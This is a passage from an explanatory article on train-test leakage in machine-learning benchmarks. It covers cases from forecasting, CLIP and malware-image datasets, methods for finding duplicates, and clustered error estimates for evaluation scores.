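The rainfall results are harder to reconcile with an earlier test of direct leakage in Moirai. The GIFT-Eval paper retrained Moirai without any of its benchmark's data and compared it with an older version that had trained on some of them. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the older version's percentage error was lower by 8 points on short-range forecasts and by 29 on long-range ones. Yet Yang and colleagues found no sign of memorisation in Moirai after 320 exposures. Model size may explain part of the discrepancy. The older version's advantage averaged 34 points for the large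 Moirai but only 4 for the small one, and only the small one could be trained stably in the planting experiment.

The averages also need some caution because the benchmark's series were not the only difference between the two Moirai versions' training data. In Meyer and colleagues' table, six pairs of figures for hourly traffic in Seattle also appear under another dataset, shifted by one forecast range, which looks like a copying error. Two of these figures, 0.47 and 1.18, form one of the largest gaps in the table, so counting them twice raises the average.

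### Sketches in CLIP's training data

For image models, researchers have removed the related items from the training data and trained the model again. CLIP, an image model trained on captioned web pictures, does well on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings of ImageNet's classes. These drawings are less unfamiliar to CLIP than to a model trained on ImageNet's photographs. LAION-400M, the dataset used to train an open version of CLIP, contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy is 35% on sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

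Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether such matches explain the overall score. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than that image. This removed 8.3 million of 201 million images and left a collection that was no closer to any sketch than ImageNet is.

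A CLIP model trained from scratch on the remaining data scored 44.8%, compared with 50.2% before the deletion. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14% of the sketches right, so the closest matches account for roughly 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. The same procedure for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

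This rules out near-copies as the main explanation, at least when similarity is measured with vectors from another CLIP model. Less similar images could still help, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the deletion removes very similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and horses, from which a model can learn how drawings represent animals.

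*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) follows up by removing the whole style. Its researchers used classifiers to separate natural photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, then trained CLIP only on photographs, using up to 57 million of them. These models did significantly worse on renditions than models trained on the same number of unsorted images, at every dataset size tested. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP has a weak ability to combine a familiar object with a familiar style, such as dogs with sketches, and that this ability depends on the training mix.

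So the near-copies matter less than general familiarity with drawings, much as practice mattered more than particular duplicates in the MuSR experiment. CLIP's result on ImageNet-Sketch can count as zero-shot for the collection, since CLIP wasn't trained on the collection itself, but not for sketches in general.

### Overlap reports and withheld tests

Zhang and colleagues want developers to publish either their training data or figures on how much of each test set the data contain. They examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found adequate information for nine. Four of these had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published overlap figures or described how they filtered the data.

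Zhang and colleagues didn't judge how good the methods were, which limits what can be concluded from a low overlap figure. Standard filters compare wording and miss semantic duplicates, so an overlap report based on one helps detect direct leakage but provides almost no evidence about indirect leakage. Open data allow a better search for duplicates, but they also expose the developer to criticism that secretive competitors avoid, and Spiesberger and colleagues warn against concluding that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated.

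Outsiders who can't see the pretraining data can look for traces of it in the model. *TSFMAudit* (2026) does this for whole datasets, by briefly training a forecasting model on each one and recording how quickly its error falls and how far its parameters move. Yang and colleagues tried five scores, one based only on parameter movement and four based on the model's error. All five detected heavily planted copies, but none could identify which rain gauges Chronos had trained on. A negative result from such a test is weak evidence that a model was not trained on the data.

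Withholding the test set makes copies less likely, but outsiders then have to trust one organisation's judgement that the questions are sound. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can reach a model through merged datasets, continued pretraining or distillation (training on another model's outputs). Secrecy also protects only the items, so even if the makers of the news benchmark never publish their questions, the reports of the strike and the deal remain on the web.

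### Test data from after training

Meyer and colleagues propose letting developers train on any data but testing only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This prevents both direct leakage and leakage through a common cause, as long as the test data stay newer than the models. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) presents TimesX, a benchmark built this way, with dated tasks and an automated process for adding new ones. But regular renewal costs money and makes it harder to compare scores from different years.

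Comparing scores on old and new data can give strong evidence of leakage when the gap is large. Zhang and colleagues recall that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten CodeForces problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones it was given, a difference with few likely explanations other than leakage. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, because the new data may be easier or harder than the old.

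Yang and colleagues' rainfall data show how misleading the comparison can be. The 46-million-parameter Chronos model had 7.6% lower error on rainfall from June 2024 onwards, which it couldn't have trained on, than on 2010–2014 records from the same pool of gauges. But a simple statistic computed from the rainfall alone also partly distinguished the two periods, so the weather had changed. Using the newer data as a clean baseline would have led to the conclusion that training on older data makes the model's predictions worse.

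A model trained on data from neither period can serve as a control, as with the forecasting questions. In the TimesX study, two forecasting models whose documented training data exclude leakage in both periods had results that differed by less than 2% from one period to the other. This suggests the two periods are about equally hard, at least for those models, so a much larger change in another model's results would be reason to suspect leakage.

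Recently published benchmark items can still be semantic duplicates of items in the pretraining data. A contest problem published tomorrow may need the same algorithm as one from 2015. For this reason, Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, one on which the model scores well above chance. If a new version of the model improves on the main benchmark but not on the second, the gain may only reflect more training on items similar to those in the main benchmark.

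## How to check a finished split and state its uncertainty

A grouped split keeps related items together only if its makers recorded the relation or searched for it. Checking a finished split means looking for the relations they missed, preferably before anyone trains a model on it. It makes sense to start with the checks that take only minutes, since they can catch the worst mistakes.

### From shared keys to human judgement

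The easiest check is to list the keys (stories, patients or source files) in each set and look for any that appear in more than one. A time split also needs a check that no training date falls after the first test date. The Python library eval-toolkit has functions for both checks, described on its *Leakage* documentation page. If nobody recorded the keys, it may be possible to rebuild them. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* identified the source image of each of the 4,049 cell pictures in SIPaKMeD, first from the file names and then by locating the picture inside the larger images, and the two methods agreed every time.

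The next check uses hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short code, and identical texts get identical codes, so there is no need to compare every pair. The checker first removes differences that don't matter, such as capitals, extra spaces and invisible characters. Hashing finds only exact copies, but those can be common. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* found that 67 of 180 test series in PowerCons, one of the UCR datasets, were identical to a training series.

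Matching *n-grams*, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or word pieces, finds wording that texts share. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a search of all their training data for runs of eight word pieces from 208 benchmarks. The search matched at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data, but it can't find paraphrased or translated items.

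Such a search can also fail because someone leaves out a source. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic questions shared a 13-gram with the training data. The original script had checked the other sources but not this one, because its makers assumed it was used only for testing. Removing the 175 questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the model.

*MinHash* estimates the share of n-grams that two texts have in common, so it can match texts that differ by a few edited words, but it misses most rewording. Together, all the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 10.9% of the semantic duplicates they had found for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

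A *perceptual hash* serves a similar purpose for images. It reduces a picture to, say, 64 bits that describe its coarse pattern, so a resized copy differs in only a few bits. Lobandi and colleagues put an image in a group if its hash differs from that of the group's central image in at most 6 bits. Two images at the edges of neighbouring groups can still be nearly identical, so their reported leakage rate of 0 follows from how they drew the groups and doesn't rule out such pairs. A check should compare items across the split, not just their group labels.

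The most demanding check is to compare items as vectors (*embeddings*) and have a person or a language model judge the closest pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues ran this kind of check on Olmo 3's training data. A similarity threshold alone is a poor replacement for the judge. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, set a cosine threshold of 0.95 so that unrelated images would almost never match. It caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains models to verify claims, uses two thresholds and removes a training claim if either its MinHash similarity or its embedding similarity to a held-out claim is too high.

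Examining more candidates per item finds more duplicates but also produces more false matches. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they examined only the closest match in each training dataset, and for 76% when they examined the closest 100. In a hand-labelled sample, their first judge model accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. At that rate, an item with no duplicates would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false match among 100 candidates. The researchers therefore had a second model re-examine the accepted pairs.

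| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and dates | any relation on record, including chains | relations nobody recorded |
| Hash of normalised text | exact copies | anything reworded |
| n-grams, MinHash | quotations and light edits | paraphrases and translations |
| Perceptual hash | resized or recompressed images | other pictures from the same source |
| Embeddings and judgement | paraphrases, many semantic duplicates | pairs outside the candidate list |

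Similarity measures usually miss links between the steps of an event chain. The strike vote and the deal share a port and a union but almost no phrases, and a threshold loose enough to link them would also link strikes at different ports. Even if an embedding search lists the deal as a candidate, a judge looking for duplicates will rightly reject it. The judge has to decide instead whether the training item reveals the answer to the test item. The news benchmark has 80,000 train-test pairs, and one could start with those in which both items name the same port, company or person.

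### What scores can reveal

A search for related items doesn't show whether they help the model. The simplest way to find out is to compare its accuracy on test items that have a related item in the training set with its accuracy on those that don't. But items with related items are often easier, which could also explain a difference in accuracy. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easy CodeForces problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate than hard ones.

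Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and leakage has no effect. If 80% of the questions with relatives are easy, compared with 40% of those without, the model scores 82% on the questions with relatives and 66% on the others. The 16-point gap comes entirely from difficulty.

One remedy is to compare items of equal difficulty. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes measuring difficulty by the share of reference models that answer an item correctly. These models should predate the benchmark or have training data verified as clean. Otherwise they may have benefited from the same leak, and the comparison would hide it.

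Dropping the leaked items doesn't recover the clean score either. If half the questions in the example have relatives, the model's true accuracy is 74%, but the remaining questions give 66%. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, estimate the clean score as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[c_i q_i+(1-c_i)y_i\right]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the model answered item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is the probability that the item leaked, and $q_i$ is the estimated chance of a correct answer without the leak. To calibrate $c_i$, developers deliberately put some test items into the training data at known rates. In simulations, ten such items were enough for simple detectors. But the detectors barely beat guessing on items that occurred only once in training, and the method treats any benefit to other, related items as legitimate generalisation.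 It therefore corrects direct leakage, not indirect leakage.

Another check is to give each test item the answer of its nearest training item. If this lookup does almost as well as the trained model, either the split leaks or the task is easy. Running the lookup on a grouped split too helps tell which, because a large drop in its score points to leakage. A low lookup score doesn't rule out leakage, since the training item most closely related to the strike vote item may have a different answer.

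A third test is to plot accuracy against distance from the training set. On the randomly split peptides in *Refnd*, the correlation between predicted and measured strength was 0.63 for the linear model and 0.73 for the neural network on test sequences that were at least 80% identical to a training sequence. On the 231 test sequences without a close relative, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.50. Items far from the training set also tend to be unusual and may be hard for any model. Plotting the same curve for a model that wasn't trained on this set would show how much of the slope is due to difficulty.

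All three tests can also miss leakage whose effects on the score cancel out. Ramos and colleagues found that leaked images usually raised scores but sometimes lowered them when the training copy had a different label.

The difficulty of the test items can't distort a check that uses no model. You can calculate the leakage rate from the keys before training a model, and compare the underlying files to judge whether a matched pair is genuine. However, the rate doesn't measure how much the leakage changes accuracy. In the cell study, random splits had a leakage rate of 92.6% on SIPaKMeD and raised accuracy by 1.0 point, while on a second benchmark, CRIC, they had a rate of 99.97% and raised accuracy by 12.1 points. Merging near-duplicates across source images made no further difference on SIPaKMeD, so a search for near-duplicates alone would have missed the relation that mattered.

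### An audit of malware images

Security researchers sometimes convert program files into images, typically by making each byte a shade of grey, and train a classifier to recognise each file's malware family. Papers on the standard benchmarks report accuracies of 97% to 99%. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) audited ten of these benchmarks.

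Benchmark makers usually remove duplicates by hashing the program file. But two Android apps that differ only in a version string have different file hashes and can still produce the same picture. Larson and Leach therefore compared what the model receives:

1. Hash the decoded pixels to find identical images.
2. Compute a 64-bit perceptual hash of each image, and link two images if their hashes differ in at most 4 bits.
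3. Merge the links into groups with union-find.
4. Count a test image as leaked if its group also contains a training image.

Larson and Leach tested the 4-bit threshold in two ways that involve no classifier. One was to compare the labels of linked images. If two linked images have different labels, either the match or a label is wrong. On five of the seven benchmarks they later used for training, at most 0.15% of linked pairs had different labels. The share was 18.7% on Malimg and 10.5% on MalNet-Tiny. They attribute these mismatches to wrong labels, because such pairs were already common among images with identical hashes. That explanation fits Malimg, but on MalNet-Tiny the share rose from 7.7% for identical hashes to 10.5% at the 4-bit threshold, so a few matches there may be false.

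On MOTIF, they also measured the distance between the original program files, with lower values for more similar files. The median distance was at most 4 for linked pairs, 280 for other pairs from the same family and 390 for pairs from different families.

The table shows the leakage they found and the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network. For the clean split, they kept one image from each group and then divided those images between training and test.

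| Benchmark | Test images with an identical copy in training | Including near-duplicates | Accuracy, random → clean split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malimg | 14.6% | 33% | 99.6 → 99.1 |
| Dumpware10 | 0% | 14.6% | 98.0 → 96.7 |
| AndroDex (originals) | 32.3% | 44.3% | 96.3 → 92.7 |
| Virus-MNIST | not measured | not measured | 92.3 → 87.1 |
| MaleVis | 5.1% | 50.6% | 96.4 → 90.3 |
| MalNet-Tiny | 14.9% | 36.2% | 78.7 → 70.3 |
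| MOTIF | not measured | not measured | 63.4 → 52.9 |
| MalNet-Image | 14.4% | 40.7% | not trained |
| MalVis | 14.2% | at least 48.3% | not trained |
| MaleX | 13.1% | 40.5% | not trained |

(The leakage figures for MaleVis, Dumpware10, MalNet-Tiny and MalNet-Image refer to the published splits, and the others to random ones.)

The drops on Malimg and Dumpware10 are within the margin of error. Larson and Leach attribute this to little or no leakage in either dataset, but a third of Malimg's test images leaked. A more likely reason is that Malimg is easy. A simple classifier given only 32 by 32 pixel thumbnails got 98.4% right under the random split, so leakage could raise accuracy only slightly.

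Two other networks lost similar amounts. On the five benchmarks with a clear drop, looking up the nearest perceptual hash lost 16.8 to 33.8 points, far more than the networks did. This is what one would expect if copies caused the drop.

Removing duplicates also shrinks the training set and changes the mix of families in the test set, either of which could affect accuracy. To rule out training set size as the explanation, Larson and Leach kept the clean test set and trained on all remaining images unrelated to it, including duplicates. This gave up to 2.3 times as many training images, but accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the clean result.

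To deal with the second, they compared accuracy on leaked and clean test images within one training run, after reweighting the clean images to match the mix of families among the leaked ones. On the published MalNet-Tiny split, accuracy was 22 points higher on leaked images. Since 36.2% of the test images leak, this gap would add about 8 points to the overall score, close to the 8.4 points lost in the retraining experiment.

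Converting data can create duplicates. When Larson and Leach represented the malware programs in MOTIF as lists of measured features, 2.2% were near-duplicates, and removing them didn't lower the score. When they represented the programs as pictures, 19.7% were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. They also split MOTIF by time, which gave 20.6% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for random splits of the same size. The time split cut the leakage rate from about 18% to 2.3%, but it also meant testing on newer malware, so leakage can't account for the whole difference.

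### Why 100 clean test items can count as 33

Suppose the news benchmark passes every check. Its test set has 20 whole chains of five events, none related to the training set. The 100 test items are still related within each chain, so a model that misunderstands one dispute may get all five questions about it wrong.

Let $r$ be the correlation between a model's scores on two items from the same chain, $m$ the number of items per chain and $n$ the total. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the average is

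$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[n\sigma^2+n(m-1)r\sigma^2\right]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(m-1)r\right]$$

because each item adds its own variance and a covariance of $r\sigma^2$ with each of its $m-1$ companions. The factor $1+(m-1)r$ is the *design effect*, a term from survey statistics. Dividing $n$ by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

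With $m=5$ and $r=0.5$, the design effect is 3, so the 100 items count as about 33 independent items. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 6.9 points instead of 4.0. Writing more questions for the same 20 chains helps only up to a point, because with a correlation of 0.5 they never count as more than $20/0.5=40$ independent items.

The correlation can be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests models on industrial maintenance with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within rules averages 0.896, so the design effect is about 40 and the whole benchmark gives only as much information as roughly 130 independent questions. At 75% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, which is too wide to rank three leading models that scored within a point of one another.

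### Clustered errors and resampling by group

Groups often differ in size, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the error directly from the scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)}$$

Here $\text{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error, $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$, and $\bar s$ is the overall average. A product is positive when two questions from one group both score above average or both below, so groups whose questions tend to score high or low together increase the error.

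Miller applied this to Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school math problems, each given in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio between the two errors.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,030 |
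| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but measures less precisely.

For measures such as F1 that aren't simple averages, one can resample groups to get an interval. In the news example, one draws 20 chains at random from the test set's 20, allowing repeats, keeps all five items of each, and calculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Chandrahas (2026) provides software for this in *evalci*, and Yang and colleagues did the same with nearby rain gauges.

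With few groups, both methods tend to give intervals that are too narrow. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, simulated test sets with 20 people and about 30 texts per person. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 91.7% of the time when Anglin resampled whole people, and 94.7% when Anglin also resampled the texts within each person. With about three texts per person, resampling whole people gave intervals of about the right width, and the second method gave intervals that were slightly too wide.

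A formula that Anglin tested worked well in both cases. It multiplies the effective sample size by a further $(1.96/t)^2$, where $t$ comes from Student's distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. For 20 chains, $t=2.09$ and the effective sample size falls from 33 to 29. The adjusted size is then used in the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that also works with small samples. For a score of 80%, the interval runs from 62% to 91%, whereas treating the 100 items as independent gives 71% to 87%.

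Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that clustered standard errors failed on small test sets and that only a Bayesian model with group effects gave intervals of the right width. Their simulated data followed the model the Bayesian method assumes, which favours that method. They didn't test a Wilson interval adjusted for groups.

Miller recommends comparing two models by first calculating the difference in their scores on each question, because this cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. These differences can also be correlated within groups of questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 14 subjects. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs when questions were treated as independent, and six when they were grouped by subject.

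For the models ranked fourth and fifth, the number of questions needed rose from 432 to 13,621. With about 859 questions per subject, a correlation of less than 0.04 is enough to cause that increase. Subjects need to count as groups for conclusions about new subjects, but not for conclusions about these 14.

The same arithmetic helps in planning a benchmark's size. In one of Miller's examples, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time requires 969 independent questions. If the score differences between the models had a design effect of 3, the news benchmark would need about 2,900 test items from 580 chains, nearly three times as many as it has in total.

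### What a benchmark paper should publish

| Publish | Entry for the news benchmark |
|---|---|
| Keys | story number and source article |
| Group identifiers | a file with each item's story, article, merged group and set |
| Thresholds | the similarity measure, the version of the embedding model, the cut-off, and who judged the pairs |
| Leakage rates | one for each relation checked, such as 0% for shared stories, with 99.85% under a random item split for comparison |
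| Number of independent groups | 20 chains for 100 test items, with a clustered error beside each score |

A similarity threshold means little unless the measure is named, because 0.9 on one scale isn't equivalent to 0.9 on another, according to eval-toolkit. Larson and Leach would also report the result of a baseline that doesn't use the benchmark's encoding, such as a classifier trained on measured features instead of pictures.

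The group identifiers are the most useful entry, because they let readers recalculate the leakage rates and errors or draw a new split for a different use. *When Cell Crops Share a Parent* recommends labelling every item with its source and, where the rules permit, its patient. Arbitrary code numbers are enough, because a split only requires knowing which items belong to the same patient.
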